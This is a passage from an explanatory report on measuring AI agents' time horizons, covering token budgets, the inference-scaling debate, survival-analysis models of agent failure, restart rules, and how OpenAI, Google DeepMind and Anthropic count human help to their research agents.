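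McFadyen and colleagues examined why newer models do better. On five of six benchmarks, newer models solved more of the tasks and succeeded more consistently at those they could solve. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six, including the cyber suite. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

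### Where extra tokens stop helping

METR found that Opus 4.5's horizon hardly changed when its budget rose from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which seems to contradict AISI's results. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different budgets at which the two organisations started. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on two software benchmarks by about 25%, but the same benchmarks gained almost nothing beyond the budgets that evaluators already use. METR's starting budget of 8 million tokens may already have been past the range where extra tokens help most.

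The number of tokens a model needs also depends on the length of the tasks near its horizon. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of under five hours on METR's suite, and 8 million tokens may be enough for most software tasks of that length. A stronger model attempting longer tasks would need more. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take a human engineer weeks. The plateau METR found for one model in early 2026 therefore doesn't justify keeping the same token limit for its successors.

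The plateau is much firmer on HealthBench. All six models reached it within the usual 16,000 tokens, and hundreds of times as many tokens added 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent trying to break into a server can test an exploit by running it, and a coding agent can run its code, but a model advising a patient has nothing to test its advice against. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the last answer instead of the best one, results fell more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

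They also tested feedback directly. In one version of the experiment, they told the model only that its answer had been saved, and in the other they told it whether the answer was correct. The model could try again in both versions.

- On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and by 9.3 without.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points.
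- On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success.

The exam questions come without tools, so feedback is the only signal that an answer is wrong. The researchers left out multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by elimination. On TerminalBench, feedback mainly reduced the number of submissions needed. Models with feedback got 90% of the benefit of resubmitting within 5 submissions, compared with up to 14 for models without it.

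Real attackers usually get such feedback too, since stolen data or a working login shows that the attack succeeded. AISI's high-budget figures are therefore a better guide to the risk from cyberattacks than the exam results are to a model's usefulness as an expert adviser.

### Does progress depend on spending more?

AISI paid about $10 for an average run at the 50-million-token limit and less than $60 for the most expensive one. But if each new model needs many times more tokens than the last, progress may become unaffordable. Developers can spread the one-time cost of training over all later use, but somebody has to pay for tokens every time a model does a task.

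The philosopher Toby Ord argues that much of the recent improvement comes from this costly use of more tokens. He divides the gains of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, into those from better training and those from using more tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, training added 9 percentage points and extra tokens added 15, or 63% of the total. On a mock mathematics competition, training added 4 points and extra tokens added 45, or 92% of the total. Ord cautions that the mathematics result partly reflects his use of a straight trend line for scores that cannot exceed 100%.

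The essay *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes the conclusion. A task that takes a person twice as long also costs twice as much in human labour. If the AI's cost rises in the same proportion, it stays just as cheap relative to a person, and the increase only reflects larger tasks. The essay reserves the term "inference scaling" for cases where the AI's cost rises as a share of the human cost. Those gains run out once the AI costs as much as the person it replaces.

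Redwood Research expects every model to have a range of task lengths over which cost rises roughly in proportion to length. Beyond that range, extra spending brings less and less. In fields where work is easy to check, for instance, doubling the horizon might take eight times the computing. A better model extends the proportional range to longer tasks. The essay suggests that most progress in 2025 took this form, but concedes that the models that won gold at the mathematical olympiad probably relied on much higher spending relative to human cost. Its data are invented for illustration, so they show how the two explanations differ but not which is right.

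Ord's evidence does not settle it either. A science question takes a person the same time whichever model answers it, so any extra tokens are used on the same task. His benchmarks therefore could not have shown the effect Redwood describes, in which costs rise because the tasks are longer.

If agents in AISI's experiments spent their full budgets, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would cost 20 times as much and make the horizon 7 times as long, so spending per hour of human work would almost triple. In Redwood's terms, most of the increase (a factor of 7) comes from longer tasks, and the remaining factor of about 3 is true inference scaling. AI would still cost much less than people. Even a $60 run on a 12-hour task would come to $5 for each hour of an expert's time. Cost is a bigger concern for tasks that need billions of tokens, or for an operator who also has to pay for many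 failed attempts.

Falling prices also weaken Ord's worry, because a small group may later be able to afford a budget that only a government can afford today. A reader of the Redwood essay proposed testing the dispute by comparing how fast the cost of completing tasks doubles with how fast the horizon doubles. If costs double faster, models are becoming more expensive relative to people.

### Reporting a curve instead of a score

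Models may also differ in how well they turn extra tokens into results, apart from how much they know. METR researchers suggested this on 5 December 2026 to explain a puzzle in OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed set of code after pretraining and before any further training. The error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years, but two broad indexes of what finished models can do showed no similar acceleration.

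Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's proposal that earlier models had improved largely by making better use of output tokens. That would raise their benchmark results without improving their predictions much. Because the indexes let models use tokens flexibly, they would reflect both better token use and better prediction, while prediction error reflects only better prediction. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. If it is correct, two models could perform equally with a small token budget and very differently with a large one, and no single limit would be fair to both.

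McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish performance over a wide range of token budgets, state the rules on feedback and resubmission, and compare model generations at matched budgets. But of the 61 sources they checked for the five main benchmarks, 69% gave no token budget and 93% gave no limit on the number of turns. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown also called for curves showing performance against the amount of computing used, and for developers' safety frameworks to account for users who can afford a lot of computing.

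In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) plots the scores of agents and people against the money spent. The author expects the agent's curve to flatten sooner on most current tasks, so an agent may be better value than a person on a small budget and worse on a large one. A horizon measured at only one budget doesn't show where the two curves cross.

One objection to curves is that they take a lot of tokens to measure. A full evaluation of the kind Jorgensen and colleagues analysed runs each of 107 tasks five times, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, so testing one model can take up to 27 billion tokens. They found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, but these short runs were much less useful for predicting which new tasks a model would solve at the full budget.

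AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets. It would raise the token limit until a further increase no longer lets the model solve harder tasks, and only then treat a failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

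## Survival models: does an agent have a half-life?

Even with unlimited tokens, agents fail long tasks more often than short ones. A simple explanation is that a long task gives an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. If the chance of such a mistake were the same for every minute a task takes a human, each agent would have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and that number would predict its success rate at any other length. Toby Ord proposed this in 2025. He changed his mind in February 2026, when a reanalysis suggested that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. METR's data cannot establish either view, because they show how agents did on tasks of different lengths, not when in a run they failed.

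### Survival and hazard

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, such as how long light bulbs work or patients live after an operation. The **survival function** S(t) is the share still going at time t. If 20 of 100 bulbs fail in the first year and 16 in the second, S is 80% after one year and 64% after two. The **hazard rate** is the chance that something that has lasted so far will fail in the next unit of time. For the bulbs, it is 20% in both years (20 of 100, then 16 of the remaining 80), so the hazard is constant even though fewer bulbs fail in the second year.

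In continuous time, the hazard λ(t) and the survival function determine each other:

λ(t) = −S′(t) / S(t) and S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

The integral adds up all the hazard between the start and time t.

For AI agents, t is the time a task takes a human, and S(t) is the success rate on tasks of that length. The analogy is imperfect. A bulb that lasts two years has also lasted one, but METR's two-hour tasks are different tasks from its one-hour tasks, not the same ones with an extra hour added.

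### Ord's constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, started from the simplest survival model, in which the hazard never changes. A constant λ gives S(t) = e^(−λt). If h is the 50% horizon, then λ = ln 2 / h, and

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes implies a hazard of about 0.5% per minute of human work. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

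Ord's suggested mechanism is a chain of subtasks. The agent must complete every one and has the same independent chance of failing at each. The subtasks need not be the same size. On this model, GPT-5 has a 74% chance of completing an hour-long task, whether it is treated as a single job or as six ten-minute jobs, each with a 95% chance of success. Ord argued that if the model fits, agents are probably not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

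In the half-life model, the horizon at success rate p is h × log₂(1/p), so the 80% horizon is 0.32h and the 99% horizon is h/69. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had reported 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal comparison, that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two. He offered constant hazard as a rough default that later evidence might overturn, and noted that METR's human workers might be an exception. They succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant hazard would give them a 6% success rate at twelve hours, but their actual rate was more than 20%.

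In the web version of the essay, Ord adds that halving the hazard at every task length doubles every horizon. If the 50% and 80% horizons both double every seven months, the hazard would therefore halve every seven months too. This holds only if the hazard is constant, though Ord thought it was true of any survival curve. If the hazard is lower for longer tasks, halving it everywhere more than doubles the horizons, so a smaller cut is enough to double them.

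### Hamilton's falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) doubted that the hazard was constant, partly because hazards in biology rarely are. A whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person but does not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways of correcting errors. Hamilton wondered whether better AI models would show something similar, and refitted METR's data with the **Weibull distribution**, which lets the hazard change:

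S(t) = exp(−ln 2 × (t/h)^κ)

Each doubling of task length multiplies the hazard by 2^(κ−1). At κ = 1 the hazard is constant, which gives Ord's model. At κ = 0.7 the hazard falls by 19% per doubling, and when κ is above 1 it rises.

Hamilton estimated κ below 1 for every model and for people. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a much lower hazard overall, but κ did not change consistently with model size or ability. Hamilton interpreted this to mean that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go, and that people do this better: someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later.

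In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord found this persuasive because κ was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since adding a parameter to a statistical model never worsens its fit. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A low κ would explain this, but Opus 4.5's κ was much like other models'.

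The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve were each the better fit for seven models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. METR's cross-validation, which included a Weibull curve, also gave little reason to choose among most of the candidate curves. Hamilton cautioned that tasks that take humans longer also tend to be harder, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate in this data.

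The human estimate is a reason for caution too. With κ at 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the curve puts people's chance of success on a twelve-hour task at 22%, in line with METR's chart. But it also puts their 99% horizon at about a twentieth of a second, and no one is that unreliable. The curve is fitted to a mixture of people and tasks, including workers who gave up because the pay scheme rewarded moving on, so its κ is weak evidence of how any one person's risk of failure changes during a job.

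### What each curve predicts

The table compares three curves with the same 50% horizon. The logistic curve uses the slope of 0.83 calculated from METR's original figures for GPT-5.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | Logistic, GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a tenth of h | 93% | 87% | 87% |
| Success at 4h | 6% | 16% | 24% |
| Success at 10h | 0.1% | 3% | 13% |
| 80% horizon | 0.32h | 0.20h | 0.19h |
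| 99% horizon | h/69 | h/420 | h/250 |
| Growth in 50% horizon if one of six independent tries must succeed | 3.2 times | 5.3 times | 12.5 times |

The Weibull and logistic curves are almost the same between a tenth of h and h, so the data barely distinguish them. They separate on longer tasks. The logistic curve also has a falling hazard, and far beyond h it falls by nearly half with each doubling of task length. For GPT-5, ten times h is about 23 hours, and METR has very few tasks that long.

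The curves also diverge on very short tasks, where small changes in κ have a large effect. At κ = 0.6, around which Ord saw most models cluster, the 99% horizon is about h/1,160 instead of h/420. Ord noted that the Weibull's 99% horizon could be a twentieth of the logistic's and called such horizons "deeply uncertain".

If horizons double every seven months and the shape of the curve stays the same, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 3.6 years after the 50% horizon under constant hazard, 4.6 years after under the logistic curve and 5.1 years after under the Weibull. The three models' estimates of the 99% horizon differ by up to a factor of six, but their dates for reaching a given length differ by only about a year and a half, and by less if horizons double faster.

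In the last row, retries help most when the curve has a long tail, because the agent still has a reasonable chance of success on very long tasks. These figures assume that all tasks of the same length are equally hard, which is far from true for GPT-5.

### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of thirty minutes. The agent never recovers from an error, and its hazard on any given task is constant. Its success rate across both kinds of task is

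S(t) = ½ × 2^(−t/8) + ½ × 2^(−2t), with t in hours

The success rate across easy and hard tasks is 58% at one hour, 45% at two, 39% at three and 36% at four. Read as a single survival curve, these figures imply a hazard of 42% in the first hour, 23% in the second, 13% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The apparent hazard falls because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks once they are a few hours long, so the remaining successes come from easy ones. The same selection effect made each further retry less productive in Huang's GPT-5 runs.

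Ord described this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao has since proved that any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, and any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, exactly matches some mixture of constant hazards. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varied difficulty, the Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, lower than the values that changed Ord's mind. Every model faced the same mixture of tasks, so finding κ significantly below 1 for all of them doesn't strengthen the case against constant hazards. The shared mixture would also explain why κ hardly changed as models improved.

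A fitted κ of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or even rises during a task. In Zhao's model, tasks differ in difficulty, but the hazard on every task follows a Weibull curve with the same shape k. The overall curve shows only that k is at least as large as the fitted κ or slope, so k could be below, equal to or above 1.

If a model's published 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, its logistic slope is at most 1 and a mixture of constant hazards can explain the curve. GPT-5's original figures, 26 minutes at 80% and 137 minutes at 50%, easily meet this condition. But Zhao's own fit to METR's original suite gives GPT-5 a slope of 1.11, which is too steep for any such mixture and would imply a rising hazard. Part of the difference may come from the mistake in METR's software that flattened slopes until March 2026.

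### What repeated runs reveal

Running the agent twice on each task gives information that a single run cannot. In Zhao's model, an agent's chance of completing a task of length t and difficulty Z is

p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k)

where s is a constant that sets the time scale. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z (2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

In a Weibull survival model with shape parameter k, an agent's chance of succeeding on both of two attempts at a task equals its chance of succeeding once on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant, k is 1, and the agent should succeed twice on one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks. If the agent either always completes or always fails each task, two successes are as common as one, and k is infinite.

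GPT-5 is far from the constant-hazard case. On tasks near its horizon, its results are consistent enough that two runs would both succeed about 42% of the time. The logistic curve falls to 42% at about 1.44 times the horizon, so 2^(1/k) is about 1.44 and k is about 1.9. Zhao's estimates of k for the leading models on METR's newer suite also have a median of about 1.9.

These estimates point to a hazard that rises during a task, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. Across several hundred combinations of model and method, Zhao never found a 95% interval for k entirely below 1. In the main analysis, the whole interval was above 1 for nine of the ten leading models on the newer suite, but this was true for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. METR's data therefore provide no good evidence of a falling hazard and only fragile evidence of a rising one.

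Zhao's equation also changes the estimate of how much retries help. If GPT-5's logistic curve came from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, six tries would multiply its 50% horizon by 3.4 instead of 12.5. With k at 1.9, six tries would roughly double the horizon, which is close to the estimate from METR's repeated runs.

### Are the first steps of a long task harder?

The parameter k measures the change in hazard during a task only if the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the start, success falls faster with length, and the estimate of k is too high. Final results alone can't rule this out, because METR never tests the same task at two lengths.

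Zhao tested the assumption on chains of arithmetic steps. At each step, the model multiplies the previous result by one number listed in the prompt and adds another. Zhao gave the open model Qwen3-8B 100 chains, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and ran each version eight times. The model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs of the shorter version, but in only 72% of runs of the longer one. With gpt-oss-20b, another open model, success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

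These are short calculations without tools, so the effect may differ in size on software projects. The cause probably exists there too, since longer projects often come with more files and longer instructions.

Because every step has a right answer, Zhao could also examine how the hazard changes within a run. If it is constant or falling, the chance of surviving 48 steps should be at least the square of the chance of surviving 24. In the first experiment with Qwen, it was about 50 percentage points below that square, so errors accumulated faster in the second half of at least some chains. Zhao brought the error rate back to its short-task level by supplying the correct value after step 24 and setting the remaining steps as a new task, as a person checking the work halfway might do.

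Other researchers have deliberately lengthened tasks, with mixed results. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that, across 10,664 runs, a constant hazard fitted best for 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed. This lends some support to Ord's original model, but the paper compared it only with a straight line and a sudden threshold, neither of which resembles the gradually falling hazard that Hamilton proposed.

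*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs, argues that success falls faster than a constant hazard would predict. Qwen3 30B, one of its examples, completed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant hazard predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%. But the average over all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% that the same calculation gives. Differences between the models could account for part of that gap.

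The paper attributes the fast declines to errors that persist from one step to the next. Its figures also suggest that long tasks are harder from the start, before any mistakes can carry over from earlier subtasks. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones.

### When in a run agents fail

The most direct evidence would be the time of each failure, but that could mean either when the error happened or when it became visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces 95 failed runs back to the error that caused them. The median error came 18% of the way through the run, and in the larger of the paper's two collections another 67% of the run passed before the error showed in the output. A hazard curve based on when errors happen would therefore look very different from one based on when they become visible.

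A median error 18% of the way through a run suggests that the hazard is high at the beginning. With a constant hazard, the median would be that early only if agents failed about 98% of such runs. But the runs come from tasks of different difficulty, and their length depends partly on what went wrong, so this is weak evidence about any single task.

It is also not evidence that agents recover from errors. In 72% of the failed runs, the agent had information that contradicted its error before the run ended, but agents usually ignored it. No attempted correction fully removed the error. Agents may recover more often than this suggests, because the sample contains only failed runs, and a run in which the agent fixed its mistake would probably have succeeded. An AI model annotated the runs, and in 59% of those that also had a human label, the step it chose was within one step of that label.

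To measure the hazard properly, evaluators would need to run the same task several times and check every run, including the successful ones, at fixed milestones. Suppose ten runs start a task with hourly milestones, measured in human time. Two go wrong in the first hour and one in the second. The token limit then stops two that are still on course, and one of the remaining five goes wrong in the third hour. The hazard is 2/10 in the first hour, 1/8 in the second and 1/5 in the third, so the estimated chance of getting through all three is 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.8, or 56%. If the two interrupted runs counted as failures, the estimate would be 40%.

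The 56% estimate assumes that the interrupted runs would have done as well as the others. This may make the estimate too high, since struggling agents often use more tokens. Testing some tasks at two lengths, as Zhao did, would show whether the early milestones become harder when more work follows.

### Restarting an unfinished run

Survival methods are easier to apply to completion, because a test can record when an agent's code first works. Jain and Vedam (2026) used them in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* to study when an operator should abandon a run and start again. They ran agents 194 times on 19 issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and measured time in calls to the model. After every action, a program outside the agent's environment checked whether the code passed the tests.

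The hazard λ here is the chance of completing the task at the next call, so a high value is good. Jain and Vedam treat a run that is still unfinished at its limit of 30 calls as censored, not as a failure. If the agent repeatedly gives commands in an invalid format, they record a competing event, which ends the run and frees its unused calls for another attempt.

After t calls, with r calls left, the operator can compare two chances of success:

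continue: 1 − (1 − λₜ₊₁)(1 − λₜ₊₂)…(1 − λₜ₊ᵣ)

restart: 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λᵣ)

Restarting makes no difference if the completion hazard is constant, and it helps if the hazard falls over time. If most completions come late, restarting discards useful work.

The best time to restart depended on the model. On seven tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 29 of its first 35 attempts, with every success coming within 16 calls. Restarting unfinished runs after call 16 would have raised its success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%. The same rule would have cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate on those tasks from 68.6% to 26.3%. On one issue, Luna's successful runs took 5 to 9 calls and DeepSeek's took 21 to 27, so a restart at call 16 would have stopped DeepSeek before it finished.

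Luna's small gain came entirely from one unfinished run on an issue that Luna had solved in its other four attempts, and it disappeared over the larger set of issues. On seven new issues, Luna finished every run by call 15, so the restart rule never applied. On five harder issues, Luna succeeded once in 25 attempts, at call 23, and a restart would have prevented that success. Over all 19 issues, the rule changed the success rate by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to +2.5.

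Mixing tasks can also mislead an operator who is deciding whether to restart a run. Across many issues, the completion hazard falls because agents finish the easy ones first. This seems to favour restarting, but the remaining runs are mostly on hard issues, where a new attempt would probably fail too. Jain and Vedam therefore compared continuing with restarting separately for each issue, at six points in a run. With only five attempts per issue, their deliberately strict test could not establish which option was better in any of the 103 comparisons.

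A monitor that predicts failure well does not solve the problem, because the benefit also depends on the chance p that a new attempt succeeds with the remaining calls. Suppose half the unfinished runs would succeed if left alone. The monitor correctly flags 90% of those that would fail and wrongly flags 10% of those that would succeed. Restarting every flagged run changes the success rate by

0.5 × 0.9 × p − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.05

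The monitor lowers success by 5 percentage points if new attempts never succeed, but raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

The evidence for restarting was clearest for runs that had already broken down. Jain and Vedam gave Luna up to 60 calls on four issues that it had never solved in 30. One of the 20 runs succeeded, at call 17, so the extra calls produced no successes. Seventeen runs ended because of repeated invalid commands. In a replay of these runs, using the leftover calls for new attempts raised the estimated success rate from 5% to 9%, while stopping runs that were still working added nothing.

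## Human help: research agents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Jain and Vedam considered an operator who can only let a run continue or restart it. A person watching an agent can also tell it what has gone wrong, and a sentence or two may save a run that would otherwise fail. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published data on how often their research agents manage without human help. The data suggest much shorter horizons than benchmarks do, but the two companies and METR each count tasks and help differently.

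### Five kinds of help

A colleague could help an agent write the script for METR's 56-minute data conversion task in several ways. They could clarify the goal by explaining that the output should keep blank rows, or give a hint about the method by saying that the dates are in American order. They could catch an error by running the script and reporting that it fails, or choose the best of three scripts the agent has written. They could also do part of the work, such as writing the code that reads the dates.

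Workplace requests are often vague, so clarifying the goal can determine whether an agent succeeds. In METR's tests, the written instructions clarify the goal before the run begins. A hint gives the agent knowledge it lacked, which is why informed criticism helped so much more than blind retries in the experiments by Yen and colleagues. Catching an error lets the agent try again before it builds on bad work or submits it. A colleague who chooses between attempts acts as the selector in best-of-n.

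When a colleague does part of the work, the agent's task is shorter. If the colleague writes the date code, and that part takes a person 20 of the 56 minutes, the agent has completed only a 36-minute task, and perhaps an easy one if the colleague did the hardest part.

Approval is a borderline case of human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's Claude once diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer's approval adds nothing to the repair unless they would have refused a bad fix, in which case they are checking for errors.

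### What an hourly check adds

Catching errors can matter a great deal on a long task, even if the person gives no advice. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour and a constant hazard, as in Ord's original model. It gets through each hour of a task with probability ½, so it completes a four-hour task with probability (½)⁴, or 6%. Now suppose a person checks the work after each hour. If the work is wrong, the agent returns to the last good version and has one more try at that hour. Its chance of getting through each hour rises to

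1 − (½)² = ¾

and its chance of completing the task rises to (¾)⁴, or 32%.

With these checks, the agent's 50% horizon increases from 1 hour to about 2.4. A second redo for each hour would raise its chance of completing the four-hour task to 59%. The checks add very little to the agent's work because the person stops the run when an hour fails twice. The agent does about 4.1 hours' worth of work on average, compared with 4 in a single unaided attempt. If the person checked only the finished product and allowed one redo of the whole task, the agent would do 7.75 hours' worth on average and succeed 12% of the time.

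The 32% figure depends on the assumptions that later hours are no harder than earlier ones, that the task divides into pieces a person can check separately, that the person notices every error at the next check and never rejects good work, and that the second try at an hour is independent of the first. The last two rows of the table each relax one of these assumptions.

| Conditions | Chance of completing the four-hour task |
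|---|---|
| No help | 6% |
| One check at the end, one redo of the whole task | 12% |
| Hourly checks, one redo of each hour | 32% |
| Same, but the person misses half of the errors | 15% |
| Same, but second tries mostly end like the first | 11% |

The last row uses an intraclass correlation of 0.7, about the value for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon. At that correlation, a second try succeeds only 15% of the time after a failed first try, instead of 50%, so a hint would help much more than another try without one. Missed errors are also a realistic concern, because mistakes often stayed hidden for most of the run in the failures discussed in the previous section.

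### How the companies count help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled *The jagged frontier*, covers tasks that the company's researchers handed to its agents. In October, the agents finished without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models.

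OpenAI had described its method in September, in its first *Research acceleration* report (2026). An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably raised the success rates, because open-ended research is harder to judge and to automate.

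Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Counting assisted successes would therefore more than double the success rate on those tasks. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents that fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks alone could still meet that definition, because it allows for human direction.

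When a person intervenes, we also can't see what the agent would have done alone, just as when a run hits a token limit. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, agents finish 46 alone, fail 24 alone, and get help on the other 30. The 46 matches OpenAI's data, and the other two numbers are made up for illustration. Agents might have finished some of the 30 assisted tasks alone, so their success rate without help could be between 46% and 76%. Leaving those 30 tasks out gives 46 of 70, or 66%, which is probably too high because people tend to step in when a run is going badly. OpenAI's 46% is therefore a low estimate of how often agents would succeed on these tasks without help.

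The count may miss other help. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. If a researcher gives the same problem to several agents and keeps the best answer, they have helped by choosing between attempts without intervening in any of the runs.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, estimates that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, even though AI wrote most of Google's production code. An agent may write every line of a change after a person has corrected its plan, and the 88% includes changes where a person redirected the agent as well as those where a person wrote some of the code. The figure does not give a time horizon by itself, since one change may take a minute and another a week. Google also found no significant end-to-end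 acceleration of its AI research and development.

Anthropic uses a third definition. Its index measures how much research and development work Claude "led", meaning Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplies some of the ratings.

| Company | What it counts | How it treats help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tasks that researchers delegate, grouped by estimated human time | Success means that nobody stepped in | 46% at two to four hours (October) |
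| Google DeepMind | Code changes | Steering and contributing both count as human involvement | About 88% had human involvement |
| Anthropic | Research and development work, weighted by human time | Supervision is allowed if Claude does most of the task | Claude led 26% (August) |

The same work could be classified differently under these definitions. If Claude wrote a program from a broad request and an engineer corrected one mistake, Anthropic could say that Claude had led the task. OpenAI would not count it as an unaided success, and Google would count it among the changes that needed a person.

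### Naam's ten-minute horizons

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the companies' data contradict the forecasts people make from METR's horizons. Some forecasters estimate a new model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Using this method, Naam gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI available on 1 September. His central estimate of the 80% horizon from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes, and his estimate for Google is about 9 minutes. The ECI-based horizon is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google one.

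Naam attributes the gap to the kind of tasks in benchmarks. A program has to be able to score each task as a success or a failure, which favours clear-cut problems over the messier ones in ordinary work. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is plausible given OpenAI's data. A logistic curve through the two October success rates, placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of their ranges), has a slope of 0.66. It gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 50% horizon is within the range of the data, but the 80% horizon requires extrapolating to much shorter tasks. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would increase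 to 28 minutes.

The trend is just as sensitive. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. Over seven months, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by 30%. Naam's slow growth may largely reflect a flatter curve in the later month. Fitting one slope to both months, the approach that did best in METR's cross-validation, would make the 80% horizon grow as fast as the 50% horizon. The flattening could still be real, for example if vague requests cause a steady share of failures on short tasks.

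#### Does the conversion exaggerate the gap?

Part of the 133-fold gap comes from comparing OpenAI's agents with the best AI from any company. When Naam converts the benchmark scores of the models the companies use internally into horizons, those horizons are 33 times as long as the internal ones for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. One reply to Naam is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. That could explain why the original gap is 133-fold rather than 33-fold, but not the 33-fold gap for OpenAI's own models.

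The conversion also produces horizons beyond the range of tasks METR has measured well. At METR's usual ratio of 5.2 between 50% and 80% horizons, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours converts to a 50% horizon of about 139 hours, or more than three working weeks. METR's extended tests reportedly put recent models at about one working week. If the conversion makes every horizon three times too long, the gap for OpenAI's own models shrinks from a factor of 33 to a factor of 11.

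Another difference, possibly a larger one, is whose time counts as human time. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on some of METR's own software issues. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their systems well, a 12-minute task there could take one to three and a half hours on METR's scale. This alone would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

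#### Impossible and selected tasks

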